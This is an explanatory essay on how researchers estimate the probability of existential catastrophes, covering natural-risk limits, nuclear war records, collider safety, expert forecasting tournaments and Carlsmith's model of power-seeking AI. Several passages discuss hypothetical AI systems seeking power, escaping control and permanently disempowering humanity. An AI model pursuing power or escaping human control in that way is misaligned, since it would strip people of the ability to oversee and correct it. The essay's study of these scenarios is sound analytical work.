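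Other evidence fits the limits. Even the highest of the usual estimates for mammals is fewer than two extinctions per million species each year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The frequency of large volcanic eruptions is also compatible with the limits. One estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material at one every 17,000 years, but an eruption on that scale need not cause an extinction. The most severe eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

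The calculation allows the extinction rate to vary, in which case the limit applies to the average. But it assumes that natural dangers are no worse today than they were for our ancestors. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Baum's objection that natural hazards may now interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly accept this. Air travel could spread a natural disease, for example, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. But if natural disease had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the natural risk at least 14 times, or 870 times under the strictest limit, so most of that danger would come from human activity.

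### Anthropic shadow

A further objection is that people could only have found a record in which humanity survived. If humanity had died out 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to study the fossils. A catastrophe that would have prevented the present observers from existing therefore cannot appear in their past, however probable it was. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this kind of gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow". Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, note that most work on existential risk ignores this effect.

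Suppose a million planets each have a species like ours that has a 1 in 14,000 chance of dying out every year and always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop science. On average, about one of these species survives long enough to study its own history. Its scientists find that it has gone 200,000 years without dying out, but their record is no evidence of how much danger they faced, because scientists on a planet where extinction was almost impossible would find the same thing.

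This conclusion depends on the assumption that science always takes exactly 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues examine what happens if science can arise by chance at any time. Where extinction is frequent, the few species that develop science before dying out mostly do so early. If the extinction rate were 1 in 1,000 a year and science normally took a million years, the successful species would typically have developed it after only about 1,000 years. A species that had existed for 200,000 years would then have good evidence that its extinction rate was low. On this model, even if science is extremely hard to develop, the one-in-a-million limit rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the 10% limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

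The distortion can be much greater if early science is nearly impossible, for instance because it requires a long series of unlikely steps. In one version of the model, if science needed 16 steps, a species with an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 could expect to find a record about as long as ours. The chance of completing those steps within 100,000 years would then be below 0.02%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it unreasonable to be so sure that science could not have come sooner, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

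That is suggestive, but making art is different from doing science, and no human group is known to have developed writing until about 5,000 years ago. The evidence from other species is perhaps more convincing, because the extinction of some other mammal millions of years ago would seldom have stopped humans from evolving. If humanity had barely escaped extinction at Toba, other apes would probably have suffered too, but most show no sign of a population collapse at that time. Estimates for asteroids can also be checked against telescope counts of those in orbit now, which do not depend on whether our ancestors were lucky.

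### Eighty years without nuclear war

A record of 200,000 years without an event can set a low upper limit on its probability, but the record for nuclear weapons is too short to do this. No country has used one in war since August 1945, which gives 80 full years without an event, from 1946 to 2025.

Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a probability. It first assumes that every annual probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *s* years with an event out of *n*, the estimate for the next year is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 1/82, or about 1.2%. The Jeffreys prior, also common, gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. It changes the formula to (*s* + ½)/(*n* + 1) and the estimate to 0.5/81, or about 0.6%. The two estimates differ by a factor of two only because of their starting assumptions.

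One can avoid choosing a starting assumption by asking which probabilities the record makes implausible. If *p* is the annual probability at which 80 quiet years would have only a 5% chance, then

(1 − *p*)⁸⁰ = 0.05,

and *p* is about 3.7%. This is the 95% upper bound. There is no matching lower bound above zero, because 80 quiet years are just what one would expect if the danger were negligible.

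Over a century the differences become large. Laplace's rule gives a 55% chance that some country uses a nuclear weapon in the next hundred years, and the Jeffreys prior gives 33%. Both figures assume that the annual estimate falls with each further year in which no country uses one. A constant annual risk of 1.2% would give 71%, and one of 3.7% would give 98%. The forecasters whom Tetlock's team questioned in 1997 gave roughly 40%, which lies between the figures from the two rules, so it would be hard to show from the record that they were wrong.

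A longer record would lower all the estimates, but the factor of two would remain as long as no event had occurred. People can also disagree about what to count. Including 1945 gives one year with an event out of 81, for which Laplace's rule gives 2.4%. One can reasonably exclude it on the grounds that a world in which only one country had the bomb belongs in a different reference class.

Some researchers supplement the short record by studying near misses. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Spread over 80 years, that crisis alone would contribute 0.4 to 0.6% to the annual probability of war. His estimate can't be tested, because the crisis can't be repeated to see how often it leads to war. Beard and colleagues describe a more elaborate estimate by Martin Hellman, who multiplied the probabilities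 of four steps that could lead to war through a similar crisis. But these probabilities are partly matters of judgement, and Beard and colleagues note that Hellman openly selected his evidence so as not to appear alarmist.

Estimating the risk of extinction from nuclear war also requires the probability that such a war would cause extinction, which cannot be estimated from the record. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would. On Kennedy's lower odds, the risk of extinction in 1962 was then about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their weakest limit on natural risks. Using Laplace's 1.2% instead, and counting any use of a nuclear weapon as a nuclear war, the risk is 1 in 82,000 a year, close to the limit of 1 in 87,000 on natural risks. It falls to 1 in 820,000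 a year if only one war in ten thousand would cause extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human activity probably poses a greater danger than nature does. They may well be right, but they acknowledge that this part of their argument is far more speculative than the limit on natural risks.

### Why natural records do not cover new technology

The survival limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or diminished over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 0.04% of the last 200,000 years, so the long period before them provides almost no evidence about how dangerous they are. One could use only the years since a technology appeared, but this does not help much. The annual risk at which humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving for *t* years is

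1 − 0.1^(1/*t*).

For 200,000 years of survival, this calculation gives an upper limit of 1 in 87,000 on the annual probability of extinction. For 80 years the limit is nearly 3%, and for a five-year-old technology it is 37%. If nobody has built the technology yet, the record provides no limit.

Extending a curve from small disasters to large ones is also less reliable for engineered pandemics than for asteroids. Beard and colleagues report that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used this method for biological warfare and terrorism, assuming that the number of deaths follows a power law. Astronomers can check the upper end of the asteroid curve by counting large asteroids, but nobody can count possible future engineered pandemics. Past attackers lacked the tools that make such pandemics a worry, so there is little reason to expect a future attack to lie on the same curve.

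People have introduced thousands of technologies and have not died out, which is some evidence against the idea that invention in general is very dangerous. But this record is a poor guide to engineered viruses or to AI more capable than its makers, because most of those technologies, such as the bicycle, could never have killed everyone. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that a century ago the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change might have seemed extremely implausible.

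However, the lack of a limit is not evidence that a danger is large. Humanity's long survival is compatible with a new technology having either a 10% chance of causing extinction or no chance at all. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about how the technology works and what could go wrong with it.

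## Estimates from models, and the chance that the model is wrong

When a danger has no past cases to count, researchers can estimate its probability from a model that assigns a number to each part of the process. The estimate is no more reliable than the model, and for a very improbable catastrophe, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning can be thousands of times larger than the estimated probability.

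### The probability that an argument is sound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what a reader should believe after seeing a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader wants P(X), the probability all things considered, which is

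P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument were flawed. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw.

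This correction matters mainly for very low estimates. If the report had said 10%, a one in a thousand chance of a flaw could only move the total to somewhere between 9.99% and 10.09%. Allowing for a flaw could lower a moderate estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion.

Retractions give a rough idea of how often papers contain serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite a study which found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, and physics may be less prone to error than medicine, but many flawed papers are never retracted. The chance of a serious flaw in an ordinary paper is therefore probably higher than 1 in 1,000.

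An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because he calculated it from the planet's heat before anyone knew that radioactive decay warms it from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory but left an important reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. If each kind of failure had a 1% chance, about 3% of arguments would be flawed. Errors in theory, like Kelvin's, are the hardest to guard against, since checking the calculations doesn't reveal them.

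### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, some people worried that it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Three physicists used the rate of natural collisions between cosmic rays to argue that the risk was below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the annual limit they calculated.

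In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth without allowing for anthropic shadow. Ord and colleagues rightly treat the episode as proof that experts can miss an important mistake. But Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion a year, which is lower than the original limit. Correcting the flaw didn't change the conclusion that the collider was safe, and the same is probably true of many flaws.

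The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that it would create a black hole. A 2008 analysis by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this in three stages. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar charged black holes that became trapped in the Earth without harming it. If black holes could be both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

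They published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at a conference of a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far greater than the estimate itself. If both unknown terms in the formula are one in a thousand, replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ lowers the total by only 0.1%.

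Adding independent arguments improves reliability much more than refining a single argument. If three arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and they failed independently, the chance that all three failed would be 1 in a million. But the arguments might share an assumption. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misunderstanding of gravity invalidated all three, the chance that they all failed would be at least 1 in 1,000.

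Ord and colleagues thought the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was good but insufficient. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of destruction given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They say nobody should assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

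This makes the estimate depend mostly on P(X|not A), the term people know least about. If the report's estimate is one in a billion and the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, setting P(X|not A) at one in a thousand gives a total of one in a million. Setting it at one in a million gives two in a billion. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post about similar arguments, objects to assigning "nontrivial" probabilities to implausible claims without substantial new evidence. On that view, people who set P(X|not A) at one in a thousand need to justify that figure, and Ord and colleagues place the burden of proof on the wrong side.

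If an argument for safety fails, readers should estimate the probability of disaster from the remaining evidence, not from a default chosen by either side. For colliders, that evidence includes the many natural collisions at higher energies, so one in a thousand looks too high. That figure may be reasonable for a new technology about which people know little else. The formula shows that calculating a risk of one in a billion is not enough to justify believing the risk is that low, but it does not give the right probability.

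Some critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, so holding on to it seems just as dangerous. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a large enough possible disaster deserves attention even at a low probability. It considers the critics' worry irrelevant to AI because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This describes the claims fairly but does not show that they are right.

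Models built on plentiful data can have the same weakness. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over about fifty years, in which the number of deaths followed a power law. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next fifty years. But the data cover three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers another seven. A slight downward bend in the curve could make the result a thousand times smaller, while new weapons could mean the estimate is far too low. If there were a 1% chance that the curve did not apply to future attackers, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction in that case, the total would be about one in a million, over 300 times the figure from the curve.

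### Chains of premises

Many models of AI risk multiply the probabilities of several steps. A well-known early example is Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that can outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how power works. Carlsmith gave the following credences for the steps leading to a catastrophe by 2070, each assuming that the earlier steps have occurred.

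| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that will not seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
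| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who now thinks the first claim is almost certain but keeps the other probabilities unchanged would get about 8%.

Small disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the total. Six steps at 80% each give a total of 26%, while six at 50% give 1.6%. Lowering each of Carlsmith's credences by ten percentage points reduces his total from 5.1% to 1.6%. Raising each by ten points, capping the last at 100%, increases it to about 13%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values himself, his total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He called the numbers "unstable" and offered them mainly so that people could say where they disagreed.

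The steps may also depend on one another in ways that are hard to judge. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages in the race for the Republican presidential nomination, gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and put his chance of winning the nomination at 2%. Trump won it, and Silver later agreed that his estimate had been much too low.

Suppose a candidate must survive six stages and is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Her chance of surviving the first stage is 50%. If she survives it, she is probably strong, so her chance at the second rises to 82%. Her chance of surviving all six is (0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶)/2, or about 27%, whereas using 50% for every stage would wrongly give 1.6%.

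Carlsmith tried to avoid this mistake by assuming at each step that the earlier claims were true. He admits that it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe in that situation. He also warns that people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so dividing an argument into more steps lowers the final estimate. If no step is given more than 90%, six steps can give at most 53% and twelve at most 28%. Using fewer steps is also risky, because a single broad claim can hide several things that all have to go wrong. Carlsmith's three-step version also gave about 5%, but he did not consider this much of a check because he already had the longer version in mind.

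Finding a mistake in an argument for safety, such as the collider safety reports, usually makes the danger look greater, while finding a false premise in an argument for danger, such as Carlsmith's, usually makes it look smaller. However, a catastrophe could still happen by a route that Carlsmith's argument leaves out, for instance if people built power-seeking systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. His 5.1% covers only cases in which all six premises are true, and he would have added a percentage point or two for other routes to a power-seeking catastrophe.

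### The average and the typical case

So far each step has had a single probability. If someone is unsure what that probability should be, the average of the possible totals can differ greatly from a typical total.

Suppose again that there are six steps, and that the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. This time the steps' probabilities are independent of one another, so there are 64 equally likely combinations. The average total probability is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. But in the middle case, with three high steps and three low ones, the total is 0.9³ × 0.1³, or only 0.07%. The total is below the average in 57 of the 64 combinations. More than half of the average comes from the single combination in which all six steps are at 90% and the total is 53%.

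The geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers, is also 0.07% here. Some people prefer it for estimates that span several orders of magnitude, because a few high values do not dominate it. It describes the typical combination well, and one can correctly infer from it that the danger is probably small.

The geometric mean is the wrong number for anyone deciding how likely the catastrophe is. If there were 64 planets, one for each combination, on average one would suffer the catastrophe. An insurer using the geometric mean would expect only 0.05 catastrophes and charge about a twentieth of what the insurance should cost. The geometric mean is also zero if any value is zero, however high the others are. The right credence is the ordinary average, weighted by plausibility, as it is for the forecaster torn between 1 in 100 and one in a million.

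The spread still matters for deciding what to do next. In this example, if research identified the true combination, the risk would usually turn out to be far below 1.6%, but occasionally above 50%. Someone who knew only the average would not know that the research could be so valuable.

The average depends on whether the uncertainties are correlated. If the six steps are either all at 90% or all at 10%, with equal probability, the average rises from 1.6% to 27%, as in the example of the candidate. This could easily happen with AI, since someone who underestimates how hard these systems are to design safely may also underestimate how hard they are to stop. Carlsmith found that drawing values at random for each premise narrowed his range of 1% to 40%, but he noted that this method misses some correlations.

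### Disputed premises and different endpoints

People can also disagree about whether there is any good argument for a premise. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the idea that AI systems with many different goals would seek power because power would help them achieve those goals. Carlsmith's third and fourth claims both draw on this idea.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but thinks much more is needed to show that a system would pursue it until humanity had permanently lost control. Money would help him with many goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things. A dangerous AI system would have to care so little about people that it was willing to disempower them to achieve its goals. He argues that the usual examples of badly specified goals come from simple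 systems that could not understand what people wanted. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about how a far more capable system would act if it had real power, but Thorstad's main point does not depend on that evidence. He asks for an argument that such a system would pursue power to a catastrophic degree because power is useful, and he thinks the leading attempts to give one fail.

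Accepting this criticism could lower the estimate a little or a great deal. If a reader halves Carlsmith's credences in the third and fourth claims, the total falls from 5.1% to 1.3%. If she lowers them to 5% each, it falls to about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Thorstad gives no such numbers. A premise that nobody has established may still be true, so how far to lower the estimate depends on how plausible the premise seems without the failed arguments.

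A result can also change because people have different outcomes in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The last could happen gradually, as institutions handed more decisions to machines, while people remained alive and even prosperous. An argument for one outcome does not necessarily support the others. An argument that AI could cause extinction would have to explain why nobody would survive, even though people live in many different places and conditions.

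Carlsmith's first five claims, which end with humanity losing power, have a combined probability of 5.4%. He gave 95% to the last claim, that this would be an existential catastrophe. An estimate of extinction risk would replace that last step with the chance that losing power leads to everyone's death. A reader who puts this chance at 50% gets 2.7%, and one who puts it at 10% gets 0.5%. Both may agree with Carlsmith about everything AI would do up to that point, but if they report their answers as "the risk from AI", they will appear to disagree with him by a factor of about two or ten.

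Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any probabilities, and they reject a single formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and similar factors. A person misusing an obedient system and a system escaping control are different dangers, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other. This is a reason to model them separately, though each step still requires judgement.

### A review of the methods

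Carlsmith at least gave his steps, so that others could replace them with their own, but many researchers do not give theirs. In a 2020 review, Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about human extinction, or lesser disasters associated with it, across 13 kinds of hazard. Of their sources, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to specific data, models or analytical arguments.

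They informally rated ten methods on four criteria: how well the method used the limited evidence (rigour), how well it handled and reported uncertainty, whether a small research group could use it (accessibility), and whether its results would help people set policy or priorities (utility).

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments about humanity's prospects | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
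| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Opinions weighted by quality | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
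| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

One abstract argument, the "doomsday argument", is that we are unlikely to be among the first few per cent of all the people who will ever live. Its supporters have drawn very different conclusions from it. One version gives a less than 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within the next 5,100 years, while another gives a 20% chance that it will die out within the next century.

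Fault trees start from a disaster and work backwards through the events that could cause it, showing which must happen together and which would be enough alone. Bayesian networks are similar but also represent how one event changes the probability of another, which Silver's calculation left out. At the time of the review, nobody had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly. Beard and colleagues warn that where evidence is scarce, the results can depend heavily on the modeller's starting probabilities.

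Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the chance that research on dangerous influenza viruses would start a pandemic. They multiplied the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it would escape and spread. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than 10 million because they interpreted the evidence about laboratory safety differently. The clear formula made it easier to see where they disagreed, but did little to help them agree.

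Beard and colleagues concluded that no method was best for every purpose, but they were more critical of how existential risk researchers used the methods. These researchers often repeat poor estimates when better ones exist, and many give a precise figure without saying how unsure they are or how they reached it. The reviewers suspected that the main reason was reputation, since admitting uncertainty can make a researcher seem less credible and explaining one's reasoning makes mistakes easier to find.

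In a summary of his reply, written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), Seth Baum points out that the methods rated as producing better results tend to be harder to use. The table largely supports him, although weighting opinions by quality is rated both difficult and poor. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted this trade-off in *Existential Risk Assessment*, but replied that researchers could easily improve both the rigour and the accessibility of their work.

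Baum also questions whether estimating the probability is always worth the effort. If an action reduces a risk and has no drawbacks, it is worth taking whether the risk is 1% or one in a million, though few actions are like that. He adds that people who make important decisions often do so without such estimates, and are often more interested in the analysis behind them. A government might learn more from seeing which failures would have to occur together than from an estimate of 5%.

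## Estimates from experts and forecasters

When researchers can't get a probability from past cases or a trusted model, they often ask well-informed people for estimates. They have to decide whom to ask, and how to encourage careful answers to a question that nobody can score for decades, if ever. The most thorough attempt so far is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

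### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

About half of the tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts, mostly in AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director about how the tournament worked.

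Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasons throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

All participants estimated the chances of extinction and catastrophe by several dates up to 2100, and answered some shorter-range questions on subjects such as AI progress. "Extinction" included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Karger says writing the definitions took about six months, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean everything from annoyance to extinction.

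The organisers set money aside to reward accurate answers to questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. They could not do this for 2100, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting the end of the world. For the later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people according to how closely they predict other people's forecasts. Each participant gave a personal estimate, which earned nothing, and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

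If the other group is careful and well informed, the best way to predict its answer should be to work out the right answer. Karger describes an experiment that supports this for ordinary questions. He and his colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and asked them questions that would soon have answers. They paid one group for accuracy, paid another for predicting what superforecasters would say, and offered the third no reward for either. The two rewarded groups did about equally well, and both did better than the third.

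Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting another group's answers, but nobody knows whether that group is accurate about extinction. Someone who believes the true risk is 5% but expects superforecasters to say 0.5% will score best by predicting 0.5%, even if the superforecasters are wrong.

### The estimates and the spread around them

These were the median estimates for 2100 at the end of the tournament. For particular dangers, the experts are the specialists in that danger.

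| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |

The experts and superforecasters agreed about natural causes, for which the geological record gives some guidance. Their estimate of 0.004%, or about 1 in 25,000, is compatible with the limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's long survival. Karger takes this agreement as evidence that the experts were not inclined to give high numbers for everything. For AI and nuclear war, where the record gives much less guidance, the experts' estimates were seven or eight times the superforecasters'.

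The gap also depended on the size of the disaster. The experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters' for extinction but only about twice as high for catastrophe. For smaller disasters, the gap may disappear. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey of a different panel, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did 100 billion dollars of damage. The median expert gave 62%. The superforecasters evidently think AI could do serious harm but doubt that it would kill everyone.

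The superforecasters rated the risk from engineered pandemics far lower than Ord did. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from them at about 1 in 30. The median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction by 2100, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute. Ord's category is broader and his period slightly longer, but these differences could hardly explain a factor of more than 300. The organisers asked about engineered pathogens only in one survey after the tournament, because their funders feared that discussion could spread dangerous information.

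The medians also don't show how widely members of each group disagreed. The five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores gave a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts and lower than the superforecasters' median. The 16 superforecasters with the best scores gave a median of 0.088%. In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of the danger.

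The superforecasters' higher reciprocal scores would favour the lower estimates if such scores were a sign of accuracy about the distant future, but nobody has shown that they are. Hadshar adds that the higher scores came from predicting other superforecasters. The superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may simply have known one another's opinions.

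The Forecasting Research Institute's published confidence intervals can also give a false impression of agreement, because they measure how precisely the sample locates the median answer. A reader of its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noticed that, for total extinction risk, the top of the superforecasters' interval was only about twice the bottom. If half of a large group answered 1%, a quarter zero and a quarter 50%, the median would be 1% with a very narrow interval, even though many members disagreed sharply.

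The participants were also not a random sample. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common. Half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger also suspects biases in opposite directions. The most worried experts may have thought they had more urgent things to do, and three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they considered the risks too small to be interesting.

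### Four months without agreement

Discussion mostly failed to bring the groups together, although the organisers had hoped it would and paid people for persuading others. The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points shrank by about half, but the experts' estimate was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

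Even that change could have happened without either group persuading the other. When people respond to new evidence by Bayes' rule, they multiply their odds by a factor that reflects how strongly the evidence favours one side. Suppose reassuring news about AI safety halved everyone's estimated odds of extinction. An estimate of 6% would fall to about 3.1% and one of 0.5% to about 0.25%. The gap would shrink from 5.5 percentage points to 2.8, close to the 2.6 at which the tournament ended. Karger mentions news during the tournament as one possible cause. He also doubts the result's statistical significance, because people who had been talking for months were not giving independent answers.

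The format may explain some of the failure. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement complained of hastily written notes, waits of more than a week for replies, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Karger recalls exchanges in which an expert cited Ord's numbers and a superforecaster answered that these were one philosopher's opinion, after which neither made progress. On other questions, people pointed out facts their opponents had overlooked, and some opponents changed their minds.

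Another explanation, suggested by Karger and colleagues, is that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when there was little risk of embarrassment. In support, they report that participants strongly concerned about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. These findings fit the explanation but do not establish it, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after many years would also give ordinary forecasts for the near future and alarming ones for later.

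People who thought AI was especially dangerous also tended to think the same of nuclear weapons and biological risks. Karger thinks this may reflect a factual disagreement about how fragile the world is in general, but he accepts that some people may just be too optimistic or too pessimistic about everything.

### The first results

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on these questions and published a summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

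Both groups underestimated progress in AI. These are the average probabilities they had given to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
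| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The averages are 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in an earlier exercise, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt followed forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023 and also found that both AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress. The four results in the table all stemmed from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence against the superforecasters than four unrelated surprises would be. But they concern the technology the two groups disagreed about most, and the experts were less wrong about it.

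By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were further off on both, so a general rule of trusting specialists on new technology would have failed here.

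The participants' forecasts were also compared with two very simple rules, one always assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. On average, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The institute explains that the rules suited many of the questions, which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the median still did not outperform the extended trend.

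The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant. The participants' track records therefore give no grounds for choosing between the extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

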